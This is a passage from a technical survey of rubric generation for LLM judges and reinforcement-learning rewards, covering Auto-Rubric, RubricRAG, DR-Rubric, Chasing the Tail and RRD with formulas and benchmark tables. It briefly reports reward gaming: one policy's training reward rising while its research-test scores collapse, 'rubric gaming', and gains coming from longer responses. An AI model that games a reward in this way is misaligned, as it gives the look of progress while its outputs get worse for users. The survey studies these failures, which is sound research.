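A rubric generator can move further from individual responses by working from what many comparisons have in common. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method first released as Auto-Rubric, which trains no model and produces one rubric that a judge can reuse on new prompts.

The method works through preference pairs in small batches. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that explain the preference, and a judge tries to pick the better response with them. If it fails, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The criteria then go into a common pool, where many say nearly the same thing. To choose a compact set, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a vector whose direction reflects its meaning, and maximise the coding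 rate:

$$C(R)=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}|R|}E_R^{\top}E_R\right)$$

Here $R$ is a set of $|R|$ criteria, the columns of $E_R$ are their embeddings, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ sets how much imprecision to tolerate. The coding rate is higher when the embeddings point in different directions. For example, with embeddings of length 1 and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.25$, one criterion gives a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, and then adding a copy of either lowers it to 1.07. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises the coding rate most, and stops when the gain becomes too small.

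This removes repetition, but the formula doesn't measure importance or truth, so it can select an eccentric criterion over an essential one that resembles something already in the set. The preference data are used only earlier, when the judge checks each criterion against the pair it came from.

Finally, a language model groups the selected criteria into a few broad themes, each with concrete checks, in a format called Theme-Tips. For the labour prompt, a theme such as safety might include the tip "says when the reader needs urgent professional help", which would also apply to a question about chest pain or a gas leak. The rubric would not mention childbirth unless one of the original pairs concerned it.

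The process settled after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria grouped into five themes. Using this rubric, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, 6.54 points more than without it. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data. The comparison makes the rubric look more data-efficient than it is, because Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good responses in training, and the 70 pairs only had to direct that knowledge. The scores also can't be compared across studies. These figures imply that Qwen3-8B scored about 74% without a rubric, far above the 57.0% that Yue and colleagues measured, so the two teams must have run the test differently.

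A reusable rubric is probably better suited to comparing responses than to scoring them one at a time. *RubricRAG* tested human-written HealthBench criteria at three levels of detail: five broad qualities, 37 criteria shared between many prompts, and the full rubric for each prompt. Judges from the Qwen family picked the physician's response over a poor one most reliably with the full rubric. Both responses often met the broader criteria, which produced ties. The test favours specific criteria, since the poor responses followed rubrics for unrelated prompts, but the ties are still a problem for training. A judge comparing two responses can still prefer the clearer one, but a yes-or-no verifier passes both, which gives GRPO no signal from the difference between them.

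### Several assigned roles

Fu and colleagues return to a separate rubric for each prompt, and try to widen its coverage without labels or references. In Multi-Role Rubric Generation, the same model writes criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model gets the prompt and one sample response, and typically writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. A program then pools the lists and deletes criteria that repeat an earlier one word for word.

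In one example, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. The single-role rubric rewards a response for listing them all, while the multi-role rubric rewards it for saying that this is impractical and setting a narrower scope. For the woman in labour, the domain expert might ask whether the response covers cord prolapse, and the linguist might ask whether someone in pain could follow the sentences.

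The table shows how accurately Qwen2.5-3B judged responses using rubrics it had written in different ways. Random guessing would score about 25% on RewardBench 2, where most questions have one good response and three bad ones, and 50% on JudgeBench.

| Rubric generation | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Single role, prompt alone | 29.4% | 35.1% |
| Single role, one sample response | 40.3% | 40.9% |
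| Single role, one sample response, repeated five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| Five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |
| Five roles, overlapping criteria merged by a model | 46.2% | 47.1% |

Several JudgeBench scores are well below chance, probably because a short yes-or-no rubric often gives both responses the same total and a tie does not count as correct. Any method that adds criteria will then look better simply by breaking ties, so the third row is the most important comparison. Five repetitions of the single-role method added about 4 points, and using five roles instead added another 7 to 10. Repetition probably produces more near-duplicate criteria than role-playing, so the two rubrics may still differ in their number of distinct criteria. The role prompts also include hand-written lists of things to look for, such as outdated advice and missing warnings, which may matter more than the personas.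 Fu and colleagues ran the repetition control only on the smallest model, but the advantage of five roles over one single-role rubric with a sample response held for all five models.

The program deletes only exact copies, so several roles can produce differently worded criteria for hospital transfer, which multiplies its weight. Fu and colleagues defend this by arguing that agreement between roles is a sign of importance. The last row of the table supports keeping the overlaps, though merging them also leaves fewer criteria to break ties.

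Multi-role rubrics also gave the best reward in the training experiment with the Qwen2.5-3B policy. The policy trained with them scored 63.7 on BiGGen Bench and 32.1 on the hard subset of HealthBench, against 62.0 and 28.7 for single-role rubrics with a sample response. Within the HealthBench result, communication quality rose from 43.0 to 55.1 and instruction following from 35.5 to 42.0, while accuracy fell from 25.8 to 24.3 and completeness from 19.5 to 18.7. With the extra roles, the policy seems to have learned to communicate better without improving its medical content. This is roughly what one would expect, since asking GPT-4o to act as a doctor does not give it new medical knowledge.

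### Expert rubrics for similar prompts

*RubricRAG* retrieves rubrics that experts have already written. A search model finds the HealthBench prompts closest in meaning to the new one, and the generator receives 20 of them with their physicians' rubrics before it writes its own. For the labour prompt, Qwen3-14B produced 12 criteria this way. The table compares some of them with the other two rubrics and gives the points in brackets.

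| Topic | Physicians | Prompt alone | Retrieved rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Staff will arrange urgent transfer (10) | Recommends immediate transfer (5) | Advises calling for help and transfer (10); says that complications require rapid escalation (10); fails to stress transfer (−10) |
| Care while waiting | Uterine massage, cold packs and salty water for heavy bleeding after birth (7) | None | Monitoring, hydration and preparation for transport (8) |
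| Cord prolapse | Raise the hips, do not push the cord back (7) | None | None |
| Limited resources | Takes the setting into account (8) | Avoids treatments that need missing equipment (−3) | Ignores the setting (−9) |

The retrieved rubrics made the criteria more practical, but the criteria still omit the specific first aid. The retrieved rubrics also led to repetition, with three criteria about transfer. Together, these create a 30-point gap between a response that stresses transfer and one that does not, in a rubric whose positive weights total 57. One criterion still has the wrong sign, deducting 10 points for avoiding unsafe interventions.

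Across the evaluation sets combined, retrieval cut the share of expert criteria with no reasonably similar counterpart in the generated rubric from 56% to 41%. It also cut the share of generated criteria with no expert counterpart from 56% to 42%. The paper calls these unmatched generated criteria hallucinations, though a criterion can be correct and useful even if no physician thought of it. The share of near-duplicate pairs within a rubric rose from 13% to 17%.

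The rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.426 for the prompt alone to 0.545, but retrieval accounts for only part of this gain. Random examples raised the correlation to 0.466 and examples from similar prompts raised it to 0.495, a difference of 0.029, which is small for a test of 300 prompts. Switching off the model's step-by-step reasoning before it wrote the rubric produced the rest of the gain, from 0.495 to 0.545.

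Retrieval also needs a collection of expert rubrics in the right field, which most fields still lack.

### Researching the question first

Mei and colleagues' DR-Rubric works from the prompt and the results of an agent's searches, and needs no expert rubrics or sample responses. The agent investigates the prompt with a search tool for up to ten steps, using what it finds to choose its next search. Its task is to collect what a grader would need: the facts a correct answer must contain, the points on which experts disagree, and the mistakes that models are likely to make. A second instruction turns the resulting report into separate criteria, with numerical thresholds where possible. The reward is the unweighted average of the scores on these criteria.

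For the labour prompt, such an agent could look up guidance on obstetric emergencies and find the advice to raise the hips and leave the cord alone. It could then write the physicians' criterion without needing a physician or a response that contains the mistake. None of the other methods can reliably do this unless the generator already knows the fact.

Mei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B policies that differed only in the source of their rubrics. They first fine-tuned the model to use search tools, then ran GRPO on 1,000 prompts. The benchmark rubrics in the table came with the training prompts. The first three tests involve research or search, and the last three are multiple-choice exams.

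| Test | Before GRPO | Benchmark rubrics | Researched by GPT-5 | Researched by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 69.9 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.4 | 42.6 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| LocalSearchBench | 36.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 40.0 |
| GPQA | 50.8 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.8 | 71.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| MMLU | 81.8 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 83.8 |

Researched rubrics did about as well as the benchmark rubrics on the research tests, and Gemini's did better on the exams. Many of the gaps are small, and each test used at most 400 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of at least 2.5 points. More importantly, the comparison varies who did the research but has no condition without research, so GPT-5 might have written equally useful rubrics from the prompt alone. Running GPT-5 as the generator without search would test this.

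Research can also introduce errors. In one case, a neurologist asks how to prevent strokes in a 72-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The rubric that Qwen3-8B wrote after its own research rewarded responses that recommended overlapping warfarin with a newer anticoagulant, which conflicts with standard practice. The second instruction tells the generator to treat the research report as the ground truth, so nothing at that stage would catch the mistake. A rubric written from the prompt alone would probably have been too vague to contain such an error.

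The warfarin rubric came from an experiment in which the policy gradually took over writing its own rubrics. After each round of training, the improved policy researched the prompts again and wrote new criteria for the next round. The policy corrected the warfarin error in the second round without outside help. After three rounds, the 8B policy scored 78.0 on MMLU-Pro and 85.3 on MMLU, both higher than with any rubric in the table, but only 39.5 on DeepResearchBench.

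Mei and colleagues then trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, past their normal stopping point. Between the third and fourth rounds, its average on the three research and search tests fell from 51.1 to 22.7, while its average training reward rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The share of rewards at or very near 0 or 1 had already risen from 5% in the second round to 20% in the third. Mei and colleagues suggest stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value. This rule would have stopped both this run and a run with a 14B model in time, but they have not yet tested it on runs they didn't use to design it.

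## Refining a draft rubric: splitting, filtering and weighting criteria

Better inputs improve a first draft, but it can still contain criteria that every decent response meets, that repeat each other, or that reward the wrong thing. Chasing the Tail, released in September 2025, tries to fix these problems by rewriting the rubric until it distinguishes between strong responses. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which researchers at Meta released in February 2026, splits broad criteria into narrower ones, then filters and weights them.

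### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Every reward makes some mistakes, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask which of them do the most damage in training. (This is a different team from the one behind RubricBench.) Their answer rests on a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The ideal trained policy reweights the starting policy's responses according to their reward:

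$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the weight grows exponentially with the reward, the trained policy draws most of its responses from those with the highest reward.

To work out the cost of a mistake, Zhang and colleagues express the true quality of a response as its percentile among the starting policy's responses, from 0 to 1. They treat an imperfect reward as a function $f$ that puts these percentiles in a different order. The average true quality of the trained policy's responses is then

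$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,p(s)\,ds,\qquad p(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt},$$

where $q(s)$ is the true percentile of the response that receives reward $s$, and $p(s)$ is the weight that training gives to that reward. The amount of drift is the same for every $f$, so the formula compares rewards fairly.

With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward gives an average of 0.90, so a typical response from the trained policy beats 90% of the starting policy's responses. If the reward ranks the worse half of responses correctly but reverses the order of the better half, the average falls to 0.60. If it reverses the worse half instead, the average stays at 0.90.

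The analysis assumes that the reward depends only on true quality, which rules out a preference for long responses over equally good short ones. It also assumes that no two percentiles share a reward, but rubrics often produce ties. Ties at the top do less harm than reversals, but they still limit training. If every response in the better half got the same score, the reward would not favour the best of them, and even very strong training would raise the average quality percentile to only about 0.75.

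### Contrasting two strong responses

Separating excellent responses from good ones requires examples of excellent responses. The starting policy rarely writes any, so Zhang and colleagues take them from stronger models. An ordinary reward model trained on these responses may learn the stronger models' style instead of their substance. When the team trained a reward model on pairs of responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting medical policy scored 28.0 on HealthBench, compared with 30.4 when the reward model was trained on the policy's own responses. Written criteria should transfer better, because they can be limited to substance.

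The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a draft rubric from the prompt alone, with weights from 1 to 3.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of responses from stronger models.
3. GPT-4.1 receives the two highest-scoring responses, looks for what distinguishes them, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
4. The revised rubric scores the pool again, and the cycle repeats with the new top two.

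In one medical example, a girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye develops chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a clot in the cavernous sinus, a venous channel behind the eye. They meet the same eight of the draft's nine criteria and tie at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric adds 2 points for saying that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis and 1 point for noting which other nerves the clot may affect. The first response now scores 25/27 (0.93) and the second 22/27 (0.81), so GRPO could train on the difference.

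Unlike the contrastive method in OpenRubrics, this method doesn't tell the generator which response is better, so GPT-4.1 has to select which differences deserve credit. The revised rubric gives the second response no extra credit for one of its strengths, tracing the infection from the tear duct through veins that have no valves. A generator that picked out this difference first could have reversed the ranking.

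Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. The table shows the trained policy's HealthBench score and how often GPT-4.1 preferred its responses to those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubric used for training | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 29.1 |
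| Refined with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 leading models | 34.4% | 35.1 |

Stronger, more numerous and more varied responses all helped, and the win rates followed the same order in finance and general chat. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The team used one model for both so that disagreements between two models would not blur the comparison, but this may make the method look better than it is. The physicians' criteria in HealthBench are a better check, and the results on them follow nearly the same pattern. The reward model trained on the policy's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, and the draft rubric did no better, so the advantage over that model came from refinement.

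In longer training runs, policies trained on the draft rubric or on a rubric refined with one pair peaked early and then got worse. Refining the rubric with several varied pairs delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether refinement improved accuracy where it should matter according to their theory. Refining the draft rubrics with four Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs raised agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences from 40.3% to 49.2% on pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B, but only from 66.2% to 68.9% on pairs from the weaker starting policy. The larger gain on the strong pairs fits the theory, but ties counted as errors, so part of the gain probably came from breaking ties. Rubrics refined with responses from 16 models had slightly lower agreement on the strong pairs (47.9%), but training with them produced the best policy.

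### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Chasing the Tail lets GPT-4.1 decide how to change the rubric. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, replace much of this discretion with fixed rules. RRD works as follows:

1. The rubric generator reads the prompt and eight sample responses and writes a draft. In the main tests of judging, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each supply four of the responses.
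2. A language model checks every criterion against the eight responses. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the generator writes two narrower criteria to cover the same ground in more detail.
3. A filter drops any criterion that favours the output of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over that of GPT-4o.
4. A second filter drops a new criterion if an existing one already covers about 70% of its meaning, or if the two contradict each other.
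5. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
6. A formula assigns the weights, giving less to criteria that tend to agree with one another.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric starts with 7.4 criteria and levels off at about 20 by the third round. Hard prompts tend to end up with more criteria than easy ones.

The threshold for splitting is so strict that RRD splits even the criteria that separate the sampled responses best. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a criterion separates a pair when exactly one of the two responses meets it. A criterion that four responses meet separates 16 pairs, the most possible, while one that two responses meet separates 12. The threshold also favours criteria that few strong models meet. Shen and colleagues chose it to leave as few broad criteria as possible.

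### The two assumptions and the error bound

Shen and colleagues justify these steps with a model of a judge that compares two responses. Let $Y$ be +1 if the first response is better and −1 if the second is. Each criterion $k$ gives a verdict $\hat Y_k$, which is positive if the criterion favours the first response and negative if it favours the second.

The first assumption is that every criterion has a positive edge, meaning that it favours the better response on average:

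$$\mathbb{E}[\hat Y_k\mid Y]=\mu_k Y,\qquad \mu_k>0$$

The second concerns the noise $Z_k=\hat Y_k-\mu_k Y$, the part of the verdict that true quality does not explain. The noise has mean zero, bounded variance and no heavy tails (it is sub-Gaussian). The noise terms of any two criteria have a correlation of at most some $\rho<1$, so no criterion is a perfect copy of another.

The judge multiplies each verdict by its weight and adds them up. When the first response is better, the total averages $w^\top\mu$ and its noise has variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The judge gets the pair wrong only if the noise outweighs the average. A standard inequality then limits the probability of error:

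$$P(\text{error})\le e^{-X/2},\qquad X=\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

If the variance of the noise depends on which of the two responses is better, the bound uses the smaller value of $X$. Each step of RRD is meant to increase $X$. Splitting adds criteria with a positive edge, the first filter removes those with a negative edge, and the second filter and the weights limit the noise that criteria share.

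The formula also shows that splitting helps less when criteria are correlated. Suppose there are $m$ equally weighted criteria, each with an edge of 0.2 and a variance of 1, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. Then $X=0.04m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. If the criteria are independent, going from 7 to 20 raises $X$ from 0.28 to 0.80. If $\rho=0.2$, the same increase raises $X$ only from 0.13 to 0.17, and $X$ can never exceed 0.20. Two criteria split from the same parent will often be correlated, so the theory supports long rubrics less strongly than it first appears to.

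### A worked example with three criteria

A criterion that favours the better response 60% of the time and the worse one 40% of the time has an edge of roughly 0.2. If three such criteria are independent and have equal weights and a variance of 1 each, $X=0.6^2/3=0.12$. If two of them instead correlate at 0.9, the variance of the total rises from 3 to 4.8 and $X$ falls to 0.075, because the rubric counts nearly the same evidence twice.

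The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but calculating them requires the edges, which have to be estimated from labelled preferences. Whitening avoids the need for labels by converting the verdicts into uncorrelated quantities of equal variance and weighting them equally, which amounts to setting $w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$. Shen and colleagues show that this is the safest choice when nothing is known about which converted quantities are more informative.

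| Criteria | Weights | $X$ | Bound on error | Error if the noise is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 0.120 | 94.2% | 36.5% |
| Two correlate at 0.9 | Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 0.075 | 96.3% | 39.2% |
| Two correlate at 0.9 | Whitened: 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 0.080 | 96.1% | 38.9% |
| Two correlate at 0.9 | Best possible: 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 0.082 | 96.0% | 38.7% |

A guarantee of at most 96% error is no use for judging accuracy, because random guessing is wrong only half the time. The bound can guide the design of a rubric, but it can't be used to predict how well the rubric will work. The last column gives more realistic estimates by assuming that the noise is normally distributed. Under that assumption, the correlation lowers accuracy by 2.7 points, and whitening recovers 0.3 of them.

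Whitening can also do harm when the correlated criteria are the informative ones. For example, if the correlated pair has edges of 0.3 and the third criterion has an edge of only 0.05, equal weights give $X=0.088$ and whitened weights give $X=0.079$.

Estimating the correlations is difficult too. Without labels, a developer can't tell whether two criteria agree because they share an error or because both track quality, and whitening penalises both kinds of agreement. Shen and colleagues do not say how many responses they used for the estimate. The eight samples alone would be too few for a rubric of 20 criteria, because the covariance matrix would have no inverse.

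### How accurate RRD is as a judge

Shen and colleagues tested RRD on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on PPE, which contains about 10,200 human preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. The same model, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, GPT-4o | PPE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 66.9% |
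| Rubric from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% |
| Rubric with response grounding | 66.8% | 56.0% | 64.7% | 65.9% |
| Chasing the Tail | 67.6% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 66.3% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| RRD, weights assigned by a model | 72.4% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 64.8% | 73.7% | 70.9% |

On JudgeBench, RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.7 points compared with no rubric. Response grounding alone accounts for 11.2 of those points, and splitting, filtering and weighting account for the other 6.5. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. PPE gives firmer evidence because it has far more pairs. On PPE, response-grounded rubrics made GPT-4o less accurate than having no rubric, while RRD made it more accurate.

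The source of the sample responses made a large difference. This table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench:

| Sample responses from | Equal weights | Model-assigned weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6% | 71.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4% | 61.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 60.0% | 60.3% |

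Without Gemini's responses, the best result falls by 11 points. With equal weights and a rubric built only from its own responses, GPT-4o gained 1.8 points over using no rubric. Since JudgeBench tests correctness, much of RRD's gain there probably came from GPT-4o receiving a stronger model's knowledge through the rubric. Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit to varied styles of reasoning, but Gemini's responses alone worked almost as well as the mixture. Showing GPT-4o one of Gemini's responses as a reference answer, with no rubric, would test the two explanations.

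They also varied the number of rejections that ends the process. With equal weights, raising it from 15 to 20 lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3%, slightly below that of the response-grounded rubric that RRD is meant to improve. With whitened weights, accuracy barely changed. Whitening did best at all four settings tested, which is good evidence that it helps with the rubrics RRD produces. But 15 was also the best setting on the pairs used for the headline result, so that result may somewhat overstate RRD's accuracy.

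### What repeated splitting can do to a rubric

One prompt in PPE asks for an email that sells website speed optimisation to online shops. The email should be as short as possible and focus on the money the optimisation would make the shops. The draft rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on implementation details.

Splitting and filtering leave 30 criteria. The word limit is gone, and the only criterion about brevity asks for "succinct yet informative" language. Others reward an analogy, a metaphor or story, statistics, case studies, and an outline of the process. One rewards naming specific technologies such as caching, which the draft had discouraged. Two criteria reward saying that a faster site ranks higher in search results, so the filter for repetition missed this overlap.

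A 60-word email might meet all seven draft criteria but only eight of the final ones. A long email might break the word limit and include technical details, yet meet every final criterion except the one on brevity. With equal weights, the draft rubric gives the short email 1.00 and the long one 0.71, while the final rubric gives them 0.27 and 0.97. A policy trained on the final rubric would learn to write the long email, the opposite of what the user asked for.

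The filter that compares a strong and a weak model may contribute to such errors. If GPT-4o's email exceeded 100 words and Llama's did not, the filter would delete the word limit. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger model is not always right, and that people may prefer the weaker model's answer when it comes to caution, brevity, honest uncertainty and refusals. They recommend switching the filter off in these areas or checking criteria against several strong models. *Rubricon*'s comparison of strong and weak responses carries a similar risk.

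RRD's instructions create a different gap because they forbid the generator from writing a criterion that answers the question. The final rubric for a multiple-choice law question from JudgeBench has ten criteria on the rules of evidence, but none checks which option the response chose. A response could therefore explain the law well, choose the wrong option and lose no points.

### Training with RRD

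Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and GPT-OSS-120B was the verifier. They trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes a bias related to response length.

In the paper's most striking result, RRD increased Qwen3-4B's reward by up to 160%, while older rubric methods increased it by 10% to 20%. These percentages are not comparable because each method measured the reward with its own rubrics. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.52 is a 160% increase and a rise from 0.60 to 0.72 is a 20% increase, regardless of how the quality of the responses changed. RRD's strict criteria probably lowered the starting reward, which left more room for growth. Rubric gaming can also raise the reward without improving the responses.

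The benchmark scores are more informative:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, BiGGen Bench | Llama 3.1 8B, HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
| Rubric with response grounding | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| Chasing the Tail | 78.6 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 47.5 |
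| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 60.1 | 68.6 | 47.6 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD with whitened weights did best in all four columns, beating response grounding alone by 2 to 4 points. That gain is useful but far below 160%. On HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 64.3 for instruction following with whitened weights but only 50.7 with model-assigned weights, which is hard to explain because both versions of RRD build their criteria in the same way. Repeated training runs would show how much of that gap is due to chance.

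### A later rerun

In *Rubric Armor* (October 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues reran RRD and Chasing the Tail as baselines for their own rubric generator. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics, GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier, and every criterion had equal weight. RRD averaged 72.11% over nine sets of preference pairs, Chasing the Tail 73.97%, and a rubric from a direct prompt 70.11%.

| Test set | Direct prompt | Chasing the Tail | RRD, equal weights |
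|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.0% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.7% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 70.6% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2% | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.4% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 77.6% | 84.6% | 83.7% |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0% | 69.6% | 66.1% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 89.9% | 88.4% | 80.9% |
| RewardBench, harder chat | 74.7% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

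RRD still did well on JudgeBench, which Shen and colleagues used to tune it. On chat, code and safety in the other benchmarks, it scored 3 to 9 points lower than the direct prompt. One would expect this pattern if strong sample responses help mainly by supplying correct answers, and if splitting and filtering discard criteria about restraint, but the rerun did not test these explanations.

The comparison is not entirely fair to RRD. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they left out the whitened weights so that every method would compute its score the same way. On JudgeBench, whitening had raised GPT-4o's score by another 3.3 points. A gain of that size on all nine sets would put RRD ahead of Chasing the Tail.

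Yang and colleagues also trained three policies with Chasing the Tail, but not with RRD, again using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. Compared with direct-prompt rubrics, Chasing the Tail raised BiGGen Bench scores by 1.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 2.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares the policy's responses with those of a reference model, the 7B policy's win rate rose by 7.1 points, but by only 1.7 after correcting for length, so much of the improvement seems to have come from longer responses.

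### Testing each step separately

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested splitting, filtering and weighting one at a time, whereas most comparisons of refinement methods change several things at once. It used 1,500 prompts, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench.

For splitting, they compared a rubric written in one step with one built as a tree, in which the generator keeps dividing broad topics into narrower ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the tree covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria and the one-step rubric covered 52.2%. With Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 43.9% and 42.1%. Because a tree takes more calls to the generator, they also repeated one-step generation the same number of times and averaged the results, which gave 56.8% with DeepSeek and 41.1% with Llama. This control is weak because averaging separate rubrics does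 not pool their criteria, as a tree does. The measurement is also noisy. DeepSeek's figures for the single run and the averaged runs differ by 4.6 points, although both used the same method, while those for the averaged runs and the tree differ by only 0.6.

Qian and colleagues compared two ways of filtering criteria, using either rules about how a criterion should be written or tests of how it works on real responses. The tests used six sample responses of varying quality and two judge models. A criterion did better on the tests if it gave the responses different scores and the judges agreed on those scores. The table shows the average accuracy on 750 RubricBench pairs.

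| Method | Accuracy | Invalid revisions selected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 48.1% | Not measured |
| Rules about wording and relevance | 48.4% | 0% |
| Tests on sample responses | 49.0% | 17.8% |
| Rules, then tests | 49.9% | 0% |

The differences in accuracy are small for a test of this size, but the last column shows that when revisions only had to behave well on the samples, more than one in six of those selected failed the check on wording and relevance. A criterion can separate responses very well by checking something the user never asked for. RRD runs this risk because it decides whether to split a criterion based only on how many responses meet it. Its instructions require each new criterion to fit the prompt, but no filter checks whether it does.

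To test weighting, the team changed the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts fixed. Whitening lowered accuracy by 1.00 point with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and raised it by 0.27 with Llama 3.1 405B. This conflicts less with the RRD results than it seems, because Qian and colleagues compared whitening with importance weights assigned by a model, and whitening beat such weights by only 0.9 to 1.3 points in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The worked example also suggests that small effects are normal. Whitening is likely to help most when a rubric has many overlapping criteria, as the email rubric does, and removing the overlaps might work just as well.

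Qian and colleagues then combined a tree, rules and response tests in a method called ARTS-Hybrid and compared it with other judges. In one comparison, three baseline scores for Llama 3.1 405B exactly match those in the RRD paper, so they should not count as independent confirmation of that paper's results.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on 3,000 prompts, using Qwen2.5-7B as both the verifier and the HealthBench grader. With step-by-step reasoning on, the policy scored 38.1 on HealthBench both before training and after training on direct-prompt rubrics. It scored 38.3 after training on the rubrics supplied in OpenRubrics and 38.9 with ARTS-Hybrid. The OpenRubrics rubrics most often gave different scores to responses within a group, which GRPO requires, but did not produce the best policy.

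## Training models to write rubrics

Refinement methods such as RRD need many calls to a large model for every prompt. A trained rubric generator moves most of that computation into one training run. The generator is usually a small open model that writes each new rubric in a single pass, and GRPO can reuse that rubric for every response in the group. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pair of 8B models, one writing rubrics and the other judging with them, handled 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, while 7B judges that reason at length took 171 to 260 seconds. Training also lets a developer adjust the generator according to how well its rubrics work.

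There is no single correct rubric to train a generator against, so it needs another training signal. Researchers disagree about what that signal should measure.

### Imitating good rubrics

The simplest training signal is a set of good rubrics to copy. Liu and colleagues trained Rubric-RM's generator and judge on their OpenRubrics collection. The generator learns to predict each rubric token by token, without access to the responses that Contrastive Rubric Generation used, so it must learn what usually separates good responses from bad ones on similar prompts. The judge receives the prompt, two responses and the rubric, and learns to predict which response is labelled as better.

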